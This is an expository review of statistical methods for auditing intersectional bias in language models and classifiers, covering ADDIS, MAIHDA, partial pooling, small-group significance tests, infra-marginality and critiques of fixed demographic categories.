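Many audits of language models call a pair intersectional if it fares worse than each of its attributes does alone. In symbols, if u_a and u_b are the average shifts that go with the two attributes, and u_ab is the shift for people who have both, the rule flags the pair when

‖u_ab‖ − max(‖u_a‖, ‖u_b‖) > 0

where ‖u‖ is the length of a shift across all the traits together.

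Suppose a language model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than the reference group, Hindu men, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects add up, Muslim women are 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, so their distance from the reference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The rule flags them because 5 is more than both 3 and 4, even though there is no interaction.

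The problem is clearer with a single outcome, because two effects in the same direction always add up to more than either one. In the purely additive classifier with selection rates of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent, Black women are 30 points below the average, while Black people are 20 points below it and women 10. The rule would call this pattern intersectional even though it contains no interaction. The rule can also miss a real interaction. If being a woman raises the anxiety rating by 3 points and being Muslim lowers it by 3, the additive prediction for Muslim women is no change. An interaction of 2 points would put them 2 points from the reference, which is closer than the 3 points for either attribute alone, so the rule would not flag them.

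Auditors usually add a significance test, but the common tests do not solve this problem. One of them shuffles the identities among the personas many times and recalculates the excess each time. Shuffling removes the separate effects of gender and religion along with any interaction, so a significant result means only that identity matters in some way. Rahul and colleagues tried this test on 150 artificial datasets with no interactions. It flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs per dataset, and at least one pair in every dataset.

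### Measuring the distance from the sum

Their own method, ADDIS, measures how far a pair is from its additive prediction. It has five steps:

1. Fit a regression to each item or trait score, with a coefficient for every value of all six attributes and no interactions.
2. For each pair, average the residuals (actual minus predicted answers) of the personas who have both values, and calculate the length of the result, δ. If Muslim women average 0.9 points above the prediction on anxiety and 1.2 above it on depression, δ is 1.5.
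3. Create 2,000 comparison datasets by keeping each persona's predicted answers and reversing the sign of their residuals at random. Recalculate δ for every pair each time.
4. Convert each δ into a z-score, using its mean and standard deviation in those datasets, so that large and small pairs are comparable.
5. Record the highest z-score in each comparison dataset, and flag a pair in the real data only if its z-score is above 95 percent of these maxima.

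Reversing signs removes interactions but keeps the separate effects. If an interaction pushes 100 personas upward, the reversal pushes about half of them downward instead, so the average is roughly zero.

At the usual 5 percent level, 738 separate tests would produce about 37 false flags. The last step therefore compares each pair with the highest of all the chance results, which limits the probability of even one false flag, called the family-wise error rate, to about 5 percent. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this threshold accounts for correlation between the tests.

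On continuous trait scores without interactions, ADDIS produced 0.09 false flags per dataset, and 8.7 percent of datasets had at least one. This percentage is above the target, but in a larger check with 500 datasets for each of 22 settings, it stayed between 2.6 and 7.0 percent.

The researchers also tested the "worse than each alone" rule with the sign-reversal datasets instead of shuffled identities. Its false flags almost disappeared, but it found only 32 percent of the planted interactions, while ADDIS found 84 percent. The rule can barely detect an interaction at right angles to the separate effects, because such an interaction adds little to a group's distance from the reference. If Muslim women are 5 points from the reference, another 1.5 points in the same direction puts them 6.5 points away, but 1.5 points at a right angle puts them only √(5² + 1.5²), or 5.2, points away.

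The 84 percent somewhat overstates how well ADDIS detects interactions, because the planted interactions copied ones that ADDIS had flagged in real answers. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this was not "a fair contest". An ordinary regression with interaction terms, a Bonferroni correction and standard errors that allow for unequal noise found 76 percent of the same interactions, with a false flag in 9.3 percent of datasets. ADDIS was therefore only modestly better than a well-specified regression on continuous trait scores.

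### MAIHDA's false flags

The researchers included MAIHDA in only one test, where they rounded answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire. The table shows how often each method falsely flagged at least one interaction when the researchers had planted none. Recall is the share of planted interactions that the method found, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. The planted interactions were large, at two standard deviations of the residuals.

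| Method | Datasets with a false flag | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | 20.0% | 78.1% | 0.72 |
| MAIHDA | 96.7% | 76.0% | 0.28 |
| Regression, unequal noise allowed | 99.3% | 58.8% | 0.20 |
| Regression, equal noise assumed | 100% | 85.9% | 0.20 |
| PERMANOVA (tests all pairs from two attributes at once) | 73.3% | 72.7% | 0.02 |

The 96.7 percent contradicts a common reason for choosing MAIHDA. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, which used the method, describes shrinkage as lowering the risk of false positives and "ensuring reliable findings". Bell, Holman and Jones (2019), in *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, had already warned that the method's claimed solution to the multiple-testing problem depends on assumptions that are likely to fail.

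Shrinkage may still have helped. Each dataset in this test had five planted interactions, so a recall of 76 percent means about four correct flags. A precision of 0.28 implies roughly ten false flags, far fewer than the 37 expected from 738 uncorrected tests. But with so many pairs, even a low error rate for each makes at least one false flag almost certain. If the pairs were independent, an error rate of 1 in 216 per pair would produce at least one false flag in 96.7 percent of datasets. Partial pooling makes extreme estimates less common, but it does not limit the chance of making at least one error, which ADDIS is designed to do.

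### Was the comparison fair?

MAIHDA was slow to run, so the researchers tried it on 30 of the 150 datasets. It produced a false flag in 29 of the 30 (96.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 83 to nearly 100 percent). The small number of datasets therefore cannot explain the gap in false flags, although chance could easily explain the 2-point gap in recall.

Rounding is a more serious complication because it creates interactions. Suppose an answer starts from a hidden score of 2.2, two attributes each add 0.2, and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The attributes interact in the rounded answer even though their effects on the hidden score are additive. In the rounded datasets, between 660 and 724 of the 738 pairs departed from additivity in this way, most by tiny amounts.

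Many of MAIHDA's "false" flags may therefore point to real but trivial departures. The researchers did not count a flag as false if rounding had created a noticeable interaction in that pair, which happened in an average of 3.35 pairs per dataset. But they defined "noticeable" by what ADDIS would be expected to detect, so a method sensitive to slightly smaller departures would lose points for finding them. If every flag counts as false, which is how the study's pre-registration reads, ADDIS's error rate doubles to 40 percent. The paper does not give the equivalent figure for MAIHDA.

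The researchers also give few details of how they fitted MAIHDA. They say they ran it "as published", with a random intercept for every subgroup. In the published method, as Evans and colleagues describe it, each group is a combination of all the attributes, so each person belongs to exactly one group. Here, each persona belongs to as many as 14 of the tested pairs. Standard MAIHDA also analyses one outcome at a time, while these datasets have up to 82. The researchers do not explain how the model handled overlapping pairs, how it combined the items or which interval they used to decide a flag. With 738 pairs and 82 items there are about 60,000 possible interactions, so these choices could greatly change the number of false flags.

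A linear MAIHDA also assumes that neighbouring ratings are equally far apart. An ordered probit model, like the one Homan and colleagues fitted to safety ratings, would place the additive effects on the hidden scale, where rounding creates no interactions. Rahul and colleagues recommend confirming individual flags with an ordinal model. Because they did not run MAIHDA on continuous answers, we cannot tell how many of its errors came from rounding.

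The simulations that favoured MAIHDA, such as those in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* by Mahendran and colleagues, measured how accurately it estimates group outcomes. A method can estimate 738 rates well and still produce a poor list of the pairs that interact. Auditors should therefore not report every interaction whose interval excludes zero. They could instead report those with a high posterior probability of exceeding some size that matters, which the study did not test but which would at least remove the tiny effects of rounding.

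Rounding affects classifiers as well as questionnaires, because a classifier's cut-off reduces a score to two possible answers. In *HInter*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) look for "hidden" intersectional bias, in which changing two identity words changes a language model's output but changing either word alone does not. In one example, GPT-3.5 classified a film review as negative when either "British" became "Pakistani" or "people" became "trans women", but as positive when both changed. They found that 16.62 percent of intersectional errors were hidden. But two small additive effects near a cut-off would produce the same pattern. When Rahul and colleagues applied this rule to simulated answers with only additive effects, it flagged nearly every item. The changed outputs are real, but they are weak evidence of an interaction in the underlying score.

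### What the audit found

On the language models' real answers, ADDIS flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs (3.0 percent) using trait scores and 55 using individual items. These averages cover 13 open models. For the fourteenth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ADDIS flagged 11 and 56 pairs, respectively. The "worse than each alone" rule with shuffled identities flagged 52 pairs per model on the trait scores, and ADDIS also flagged only about nine of them.

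A third of ADDIS's flags on trait scores came from the 12 pairs of gender identity and sexual orientation. ADDIS flagged queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people in all 13 open models, and queer men in 12. MAIHDA flagged all three in at least 12 models, so the methods agree on the strongest interactions but disagree on weaker ones. On individual items, MAIHDA flagged between 63 and 227 pairs per model and ADDIS between 24 and 106. MAIHDA's additional pairs reappeared less often in a fresh sample of personas, but so did the weaker pairs of every other method.

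The three main flags are not independent, because an additive regression can spread one group's unusual ratings across other groups. Suppose all 12 pairs had equally many personas, and the models rated queer transgender people 12 points above the sum of the gender and orientation effects but rated every other group at exactly that sum. The regression would absorb half of the 12 points and leave interactions of +6 for queer transgender people, −3 for queer men and queer women, −2 for transgender people of each other orientation, and +1 for everyone else. In the real data, the interaction for queer men mostly disappeared once the regression included a separate term for queer transgender people, and it remained significant in only 4 of 12 models. The flags for transgender people of other orientations remained when that term was included.

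The interactions were also small in practical terms. A typical model gave queer transgender personas 0.28 fewer points on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21 than predicted from the separate effects of being queer and being transgender. The direction of the anxiety interaction depended on the prompt's wording. It was negative in 10 of 13 models with the original wording, but in only 5 of 12 with one rewording and 1 of 12 with another. An auditor who used only the original wording might have concluded that the two identities offset each other.

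### Changing two labels at a time

The researchers followed up with counterfactual tests, which compare four versions of the same persona that differ in only two labels. The interaction is

(both labels changed) − (first changed) − (second changed) + (neither changed)

Suppose a model predicts an anxiety score of 5 for a heterosexual man, 9 for a heterosexual transgender person, 7 for a queer man and 10 for a queer transgender person. The interaction is 10 − 9 − 7 + 5 = −1. Everything else in the description stays the same, so within that prompt the two labels must cause the differences in score.

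The researchers set a baseline by changing "adult" to "senior citizen" and "middle class" to "upper middle class," two small changes that they did not expect to interact. Changing "man" to "transgender person" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced an interaction about five times as large, and it exceeded the baseline in all 13 models. When "woman" replaced "transgender person," the interaction clearly exceeded the baseline in only five models.

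The most important result was an interaction between caste and class. In the main audit, no pair involving caste was significant in more than 4 of the 13 models. But changing both Brahmin to Dalit (a member of the castes once called untouchable) and rich to poor working class produced an interaction almost as large as the one for queer transgender people, and larger than the yardstick in 12 models. The models attributed more conscientiousness to poor Dalits, and less extraversion and neuroticism, than expected from adding the separate effects of the two labels. The main audit had missed this because it had too few personas for each combination of caste and class. A hierarchical model could have kept the 47 pairs that ADDIS excluded, but pooling would have moved their estimates toward the additive prediction and made such an interaction look smaller. Generating more personas for the combinations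 that have too few is better than either approach, when the auditor can do so.

### What synthetic personas cannot show

Assigning attributes independently makes their effects easy to separate, but the resulting personas do not resemble India's population. The audit therefore shows how language models respond to combinations of labels but doesn't measure how many people those responses affect. Some combinations are contradictory, such as a man described as lesbian, and a flag on one of these may reflect the contradiction. None of the three main pairs has this problem.

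The descriptions also state every identity explicitly, including caste and sexual orientation, while in a real job application or medical record these often have to be inferred. The models made no decisions about anyone, and a lower predicted anxiety score could be a harmless stereotype in one setting and a reason to withhold treatment in another. The scene around the persona often affected the item answers more than the persona's identity did. In all 13 models, the largest effect of a scene was greater than the largest effect of an identity label.

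### When names stand in for race

Audits of hiring tools usually signal race through applicants' names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five language models to rank job applicants in sets of four. They used 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Their hierarchical model gave each name its own random effect, because a language model might favour one name over another for reasons unrelated to race.

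With 150 sets of applicants, the 95 percent interval for the gap between Black and white applicants ran from −0.15 to +0.20 rank positions. The researchers then added 600 sets, which should have halved the width of the interval. But the hierarchical model fitted to the new sets gave an interval five times wider than the first, because it assigned its variance to the names. The new interval extended nearly 0.9 positions either way in a ranking of only four.

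The reason is that every name belongs to one race. If the ten Black names rank lower on average than the ten white names, the cause could be race, or it could be that the study happened to include some unpopular Black names. The data cannot separate these explanations directly, so the model relies on its estimate of how much names of the same race differ. If that standard deviation is σ, the standard error of the racial gap is at least

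√(σ²/10 + σ²/10) = 0.45σ

no matter how many applications the models rank. With a σ of 0.2 positions, the interval could never be narrower than about 0.18 positions either way. To produce the interval that Vohra and Ravikiran obtained, σ would have to be about one whole position. That is implausible, because elsewhere in the study the name effects had a standard deviation of only 0.004 on a standardised scale, and leaving out any one name barely changed the results.

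Vohra and Ravikiran replaced the hierarchical model with a regression that has no name effects and clusters its errors by set of applicants. The interval then narrowed as expected, from 0.11 positions either way with the first 150 sets to 0.06 with the 600 new ones. But this interval applies only to the 40 names in the study. The researchers would need to add names, rather than applications, to learn how the models would treat other Black and white names.

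In another part of the study, a scheduling error gave Black names weaker applications than white names. With one wording of the instructions, this produced an apparent penalty for Black names of 0.32 standard deviations, or about 0.4 points on a five-point rating scale. The researchers removed this confound by comparing names on the same applications, and the penalty almost disappeared. They could not separate the effects of race and individual names in the same way, because no name in the study appeared under two races.

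MAIHDA has the same structure, with intersectional groups in place of names. Each group belongs to one race, so the uncertainty about the separate effect of race depends on the number of groups as well as the number of people. With two races and two genders, the standard error of the racial gap cannot fall below τ, the standard deviation of the interactions. If τ is 3 percentage points, the interval extends at least 6 points in each direction, even with data on millions of people.

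## How the audits differ, and what they cannot show

The cases differ in the quantity they model, the value they pool small groups toward, the result they report and how the researchers checked it.

| Case | Modelled quantity | Pooling target | Reported result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (Foulds and colleagues) | Decisions and true outcomes | Additive prediction | Differential fairness, bias amplification | Unseen data, artificial data, small samples |
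| Census incomes (Lum and colleagues) | Accuracy and error rates | None; the method subtracts noise | Variance across groups | Simulated groups with known accuracy |
| Readmission (Herlihy and colleagues) | Error rates and other metrics | Prediction from attributes and medical history | Each group's rate, with an interval | 73,988 hospital stays treated as the truth |
| Readmission (Miller and colleagues) | Scores | Shared model of the scores | Each group's rate, with an interval | The same hospital records |
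| Scarce labels (Ji and colleagues) | Scores and a few labels | Shared calibration curve | Accuracy gap between two groups | Fully labelled test sets |
| Chatbot safety (Homan and colleagues) | Ratings | Average rater and conversation; no pooling of intersectional groups | Separate effects and interactions | Prediction of left-out ratings |
| Reading scores (Keller and colleagues) | Test scores | Overall average, then additive prediction | Shares of variance, interactions | Formulas and later simulations |
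| Indian personas (Rahul and colleagues) | Predicted questionnaire answers | None in ADDIS; additive prediction in MAIHDA | List of interacting pairs | Planted interactions |

The choice of pooling target alone can change whether a classifier passes an audit. Suppose an auditor fails any classifier with an error rate above 15 percent in any group. In the worked example of three errors among ten people, the classifier fails on the raw rate of 30 percent, passes on the estimate of 12 percent pooled toward the overall rate, and fails on the estimate of 17 percent pooled toward the additive prediction.

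Auditors can agree on every rate and still disagree about the result. If race and gender have large but purely additive effects, a classifier will exceed any sensible limit on ε, the measure of differential fairness, but an auditor who reports only interactions will have none to report.

An audit of a classifier's decisions applies only to the threshold used to make them. If everyone in a group scores just below a hospital's threshold, lowering it slightly can raise the group's selection rate from zero to 100 percent. Auditors can predict this change by modeling the scores, provided the distribution they assume fits the actual scores.

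Most of the checks measured accuracy averaged over many groups. Pooling does well on such tests because most groups are ordinary, so the results are weak evidence of how well it works for a group that the classifier treats unusually badly.

### When pooling hides real harm

The estimate of 12 percent for the group of ten assumed that true error rates vary around 10 percent with a standard deviation, τ, of 3 points. If the group's true rate is 30 percent, the estimate is 18 points too low, and its 95 percent interval, roughly 6 to 17 percent, excludes the true rate. Even if the classifier had been wrong about all ten people, the estimate would be only about 16 percent, because a true rate of 30 percent is nearly seven τs from the centre and therefore almost impossible under this model.

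Even without pooling, an audit could not have identified this group reliably from ten people. With a true error rate of 30 percent, the classifier would make two or fewer errors on them 38 percent of the time, so an auditor who investigated every group with at least three errors would have a 38 percent chance of missing this one. The auditor could also expect about 27 false alarms among 384 ordinary groups of ten.

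An estimated error rate of 12 percent with a narrow interval looks reassuring for a group of ten people, even though their data barely affected it. One remedy is to report the probability of serious harm, such as an error rate above 20 percent. But that probability comes from the same model, so it depends on the same assumption about how true error rates vary across groups.

The next table compares three such assumptions. The bell curve has a τ of 3 points. The Cauchy curve has the same centre and interquartile range but much heavier tails, so it allows for a few extreme groups. The flat prior makes every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely and does no pooling. Each cell gives the estimated error rate, followed by the probability that the true rate is above 20 percent.

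| Assumption about true rates | 3 errors in 10 people | 30 errors in 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 12%; 0.1% | 18%; 15% |
| Cauchy curve | 15%; 17% | 28%; 96% |
| Flat prior | 33%; 84% | 30%; 99% |

For the group of ten, the probability of serious harm ranges from 0.1 to 84 percent across the audits, though the evidence is the same. Heavier tails raise it to 17 percent, which might justify a closer look, but any ordinary group of ten with three errors by chance would get the same 17 percent. Heavier tails help far more in the group of 100, where the estimate is still 18 percent with the bell curve but 28 percent with the Cauchy curve. An auditor who suspects that a classifier fails one group badly has good reason to prefer heavier tails.

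More data is the most dependable remedy, because the three assumptions give more similar results as the group grows. But it isn't always available, since a hospital may treat only 40 patients from some group in a year, and labeling each one may be expensive. The auditor can then at least report that the audit cannot show whether this group is an exception.

Pooling probably also harms minorities more. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) describe a similar problem inside classifiers. Regularisation, the usual way to avoid fitting noise, improves average accuracy by merging small groups into larger ones. They divided the Adult census data into sets of people with identical values on every recorded variable. Sets of 25 or fewer people contained 37 percent of the non-white people and 9 percent of the white people, while sets of 100 or more contained a quarter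 of the non-white people and three quarters of the white people.

Their own classifier declines to predict when the evidence rules out both answers, for example when exactly 50 of 100 identical people have a positive outcome. When a set is merely small, it predicts from the broader groups to which the people belong, because declining would mostly deny predictions to minorities. It therefore has to borrow information too. Auditors can abstain more freely, because a verdict of "cannot tell" denies nobody a loan, although it may leave a harmful classifier in use.

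### The moral problem of small groups

A method for handling uncertainty can unintentionally lower the standard of fairness for minorities. Himmelreich and colleagues therefore see small group sizes as a moral problem as well as a statistical one, and they set out three requirements for an intersectional metric.

Minimal justice requires the same standard of fairness for every group. Kearns and colleagues' metric may violate this by giving small groups less weight. Consistent conceptualisation requires a metric to apply one idea of fairness throughout. Himmelreich and colleagues object to Molina and Loiseau's definition because it measures equality but tolerates severe discrimination if it affects few enough people.

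Incentive compatibility means that a metric should not reward people for collecting less data or for knowingly making wrong predictions. A classifier might be 85 percent accurate overall but 15 percent accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1 percent of the data, its weighted disparity under Kearns and colleagues' metric is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which is below a tolerance of 0.01, so the classifier passes. If the auditor collects more data on the group and its share rises to 20 percent, the disparity rises to 0.14 and the classifier fails, even if it treats everyone as before.

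Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether a classifier works well enough for each group, rather than equally well for all. For a group of n people with observed accuracy m, they calculate two bounds:

m ± 1.64 √(m(1 − m)/n)

Their "optimist" presumes the classifier is fair until the data show otherwise and uses the upper bound, while the "pessimist" presumes it is unfair and uses the lower bound. Both score the classifier by the lowest such bound in any group. For the group of ten with seven correct decisions, the optimist's bound is 94 percent and the pessimist's is 46 percent. For a group of 1,000 with 700 correct decisions, the bounds are 72 and 68 percent.

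The optimist's test could give a classifier a better score when there is little data on a group, because a small sample rarely provides enough evidence against the classifier. To check this, the researchers took 18 standard datasets and removed members of the group that determined the score. As they put members back, accuracy and both scores tended to rise, so the test did not seem to discourage data collection.

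The formula fails for groups of one, as the corrected variance of Lum and colleagues does. If the classifier misjudges the only member, both bounds are 0 percent, and that one person determines the classifier's score. The basic tests also do not adjust for the number of groups, although the researchers suggest a Bonferroni correction. They present the two metrics as illustrations rather than finished tools.

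They accept that the Bayesian models of Foulds and colleagues may be more accurate than raw rates, but say these models do not allow the same statistical analysis and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. That seems too strong, because a posterior distribution also provides upper and lower bounds. The moral difficulty is how much those bounds depend on other people's data. With the bell curve and a τ of 3 points, the pessimist's lower bound for the group of ten would be about 83 percent instead of 46. If the classifier's true accuracy for the group is 70 percent, even the pooled audit's lower bound overstates how well the classifier performs for them.

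Any method that allows for chance, including the optimist's test, needs a larger disparity to find a violation in a small group than in a large one. Pooling can go further and produce what looks like strong evidence that a classifier works well for a group the auditor knows very little about. Applying the pessimist's test to the unpooled data as well would show how much of that evidence came from outside the group's own data.

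### Additive bias and interaction

Lawyers and social theorists often reserve "intersectional discrimination" for harm that arises only from a combination of characteristics. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, contrast it with multiple discrimination, where race and gender each reduce a person's chances and the effects add up. A victim of multiple discrimination can complain in court about race and gender separately, but many legal systems do not recognise harm that arises only from the combination. Kanubala and Valera give the example of Parris v. Trinity College Dublin, where age and sexual orientation together produced a disadvantage that they say neither would have caused alone.

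A simulation of five sets of 10,000 loan applicants tested which kind of bias existing metrics detect. The table gives the coefficients that controlled the bias in the lending decision.

| Dataset | Gender | Race | Gender × race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

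They applied four metrics to the decisions, including Kearns and colleagues' metric and a close relative of differential fairness. All four were higher for multiple bias than for intersectional bias, and highest for compounded bias. In a second experiment, they gradually strengthened either the separate effects or the interaction, and all four metrics rose steadily in both cases. A high value therefore shows that groups fare differently, but not which kind of bias is responsible.

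Their stronger claim, that the metrics respond more to additive bias than to interaction, is less well supported. They rescaled every metric so that its lowest value across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1, so readers can't tell whether the additive and interaction coefficients originally produced gaps of similar size. The rescaling also weakens their finding that the metrics are correctly near zero on the unbiased data, because the dataset with the lowest value gets a zero however large that value was.

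The intersectional dataset also does not match their definition of purely intersectional discrimination, which is an interaction with no average effect of race or gender. The simulation codes women and Black people as 1 and everyone else as 0, so the product of the two codes changes the outcome only for Black women. As a result, women differ from men on average, and Black people differ from white people. The fairness gerrymandering example, where each gender and each race has a selection rate of 50 percent, fits the definition better.

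A hierarchical model with an additive prediction partly meets their demand, because it estimates the separate effects and the interactions as different quantities. But it would not assign all the bias in this dataset to the interaction. When bias affects only one of four equally large groups, the additive part absorbs most of it. If bias shifted Black women's log odds by 2, their interaction would be only 0.5, even before pooling.

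Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods that separate direct, indirect and interaction effects. In their simulation, race and gender can affect applicants' education and income, which in turn affect the lending decision. An interaction estimated only from protected attributes and decisions could therefore originate in schools, the labour market or the lender's own rules, and these call for different remedies. Causal methods would help distinguish these sources, but they need strong assumptions about which variables affect which others. In the meantime, an auditor should report the total disparity along with the interaction.

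### Testing groups without pooling

Auditors who distrust pooling can test each group separately. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's selection rate with everybody else's and reports a violation if a 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero. The interval comes from a normal approximation if at least 30 people were selected and 30 refused both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it comes from a posterior distribution with a flat prior, which shares no information between groups.

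They also calculated how much evidence a group must provide before the test can find that it is at a disadvantage:

| Refusal rate in the population | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 refusals in a group of 10 |
| 40% | 8 refusals in a group of 10 |
| 50% | 9 refusals in a group of 10 |
| 90% | 35 refusals in a group of 35 |

In the last case, the audit could never detect a violation in a smaller group, even if the classifier refused every member. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara's doctoral thesis, calls this the "no-power zone". An auditor can work out these limits before collecting any data, then recruit more people or warn readers which groups the audit cannot assess.

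The flat prior tends to overestimate rare outcomes in small groups because it pulls their estimated rates toward 50 percent. For error rates, if the overall rate is 10 percent, the same test flags any group of ten with three or more errors. About 7 percent of groups of ten with a true error rate of 10 percent would have that many by chance, which exceeds the test's intended false alarm rate of 5 percent. If a flagged group's true rate is 30 percent, the unpooled test gives a better warning than the pooled estimate of 12 percent, but it also flags many groups whose true rate is not elevated.

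*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns this test into a continuous measure and applies it to classifiers trained without any fairness constraint. The table shows the number of groups with a significant gap in the true positive rate, averaged over ten random splits of the data. The counts reflect a correction that limits the expected share of flags that are false.

| Dataset | Groups tested | Groups flagged |
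|---|---|---|
| Adult | 221 | 61 |
| COMPAS | 35 | 27 |
| German Credit | 31 | 0.3 |

The groups overlap. The 35 groups in COMPAS include Black defendants, Black men and young Black men, so a single bias against Black defendants could produce several of the 27 flags. German Credit had almost no flags, but this is weak evidence of fairness because each test set contained only 500 people.

The paper also uses statistical evidence during training, penalising a classifier mainly for disparities that exceed the likely noise. On German Credit, this kept the log loss, a measure of prediction error, at about 0.53. When the researchers removed the evidence threshold, the log loss rose to about 0.69, roughly what a classifier would score by giving everyone a 50 percent chance. But they acknowledge that a real disparity in a small group can remain uncertified, and the method then withholds the penalty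 that would reduce it. Testing without pooling can also leave a small group unprotected, though it doesn't give that group a reassuring estimate.

Other methods consider all the groups at once. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, treat an audit as a problem of multiple hypothesis testing, and use a bootstrap to calculate performance bounds for many groups together. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2026), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, search for the group with the strongest evidence of bias. Their method, Conditional Bias Scan, has four steps:

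1. Choose a protected class, such as Black defendants, and a fairness measure, such as the false positive rate.
2. Use similar people outside the class to predict how the classifier would treat each member if membership made no difference.
3. Search combinations of the other attributes for the subgroup whose actual treatment departs most from the prediction.
4. Compare its score with the highest scores found in randomised data, so that the search itself does not create false significance.

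In a 2023 preprint, Boxer and colleagues tested the scan on 100 datasets that combined real COMPAS attributes with artificial outcomes and planted biases. The scan identified the affected subgroups more accurately than two earlier methods, one of them based on Kearns and colleagues' auditor. On the real COMPAS scores, the scan singled out Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, the false positive rate was 44 percent for Black defendants and 19 percent for the others. With women included, the rates were 42 and 20 percent.

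Adding gender to race widened the gap from 22 to 25 points. The scan's score adds up the evidence from every member of a subgroup, which favours large groups with moderate disparities over tiny groups with severe ones. The scan also reports the raw gap in the subgroup it selects. Because it selects that subgroup for its extreme result, the true gap is probably somewhat smaller, and pooling would correct for this. An auditor can use the scan to decide where to look first, but a hierarchical model is better suited to estimating the size of the disparity.

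### When error rates differ without different treatment

Two groups can have different error rates even if a classifier estimates everyone's risk correctly and applies the same cut-off to all. Suppose each defendant has either a 20 or a 60 percent chance of reoffending, and a program labels those with a 60 percent chance as high risk. The groups differ only in the share of people at each level of risk.

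| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a 60% chance | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Members with a 20% chance | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

In group A, 60 people do not reoffend, and the program labelled 20 of them high risk. In group B, 72 do not reoffend, and the program labelled 8 of them high risk. The false positive rate is three times as high in group A, although the program treats people with the same risk identically.

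Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. People just above or below the cut-off show whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to two groups, but an error rate averages over everybody, including people far from the cut-off. Simoiu and colleagues (2017) showed that this problem can also distort tests for discrimination in police searches. They addressed it by using a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate the groups' risk distributions and the officers' search thresholds together.

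Boxer and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulations by raising both the true and the predicted risk of one subgroup, so that the predictions remained accurate. Scans that compared predictions among people with the same outcome reported a bias, but scans that compared outcomes among people with the same prediction did not. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues likewise warn in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when representative data reflect real-world disparities.

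A hierarchical model of false positive rates would estimate the rates of 33 and 11 percent more precisely, but it would not show why they differ. The auditor also needs to compare outcomes among people with the same label or score. In the example, 60 percent of the people labelled high risk in each group reoffend. By this comparison, the COMPAS scan found no significant bias against Black defendants, but it did find significant bias against men aged 25 or over with at most five prior offences. These men reoffended less often than younger men with similar risk scores and records.

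Different error rates can still be unfair when the groups have different risk distributions. A recorded risk of 60 percent may reflect biased policing. Even if the risks are correct, people in group A who would not reoffend face three times the chance of a harmful label. Publishing both comparisons lets readers distinguish unequal treatment at a given risk from unequal harm to people who would not reoffend.

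### What fixed categories leave out

Feminist critics object to the categories that intersectional metrics use. An audit treats race and gender as fixed properties of individuals, whereas Crenshaw wrote about how institutions and laws disadvantage people. Kanubala and Valera cite scholars who argue that dividing people into finer groups misses how forms of discrimination interlock. A related criticism is that auditing reduces a history of discrimination to a difference between numbers and obscures what caused it.

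The categories often reflect a dataset's history more than the lives of the people in it, and they can be arbitrary. Among three studies of COMPAS, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses two racial categories, Ferrara and colleagues use six, and Boxer and colleagues compare Black defendants with everyone else. One dataset in the study by Himmelreich and colleagues lists "German" and "Black" as alternative races, and the researchers left the column unchanged. Such data can record a Black German only as one or the other, and statistical modelling cannot recover the missing group.

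In its simplest form, partial pooling also assumes, before the data are considered, that no group is likely to depart from the model's prediction more than any other. History often gives reason to expect otherwise. Himmelreich and colleagues mention discrimination against Hungarian Roma in housing, French people of Maghrebi descent in employment, and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. A model that gave ethnicity one effect across all these settings could average away important differences between them.

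Analysts can build some of this context into the model by letting the effect of ethnicity vary by country, or by assuming a larger τ for groups with a documented history of discrimination. These changes would reduce pooling where there is most reason to distrust it. But they require judgments about history and power that analysts cannot draw from the audit data, and the people an audit concerns may be better placed than the analysts to make those judgments.

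A better model also doesn't show what should be done about the audited system. Boxer and colleagues warn that tying audits to automatic correction encourages people to see adjusting the classifier as the main remedy for bias, when a policy change may be needed. At General Motors, an audit of the layoffs that compared workers with the same seniority could have found no disparity, because discrimination in hiring had already determined who had seniority.
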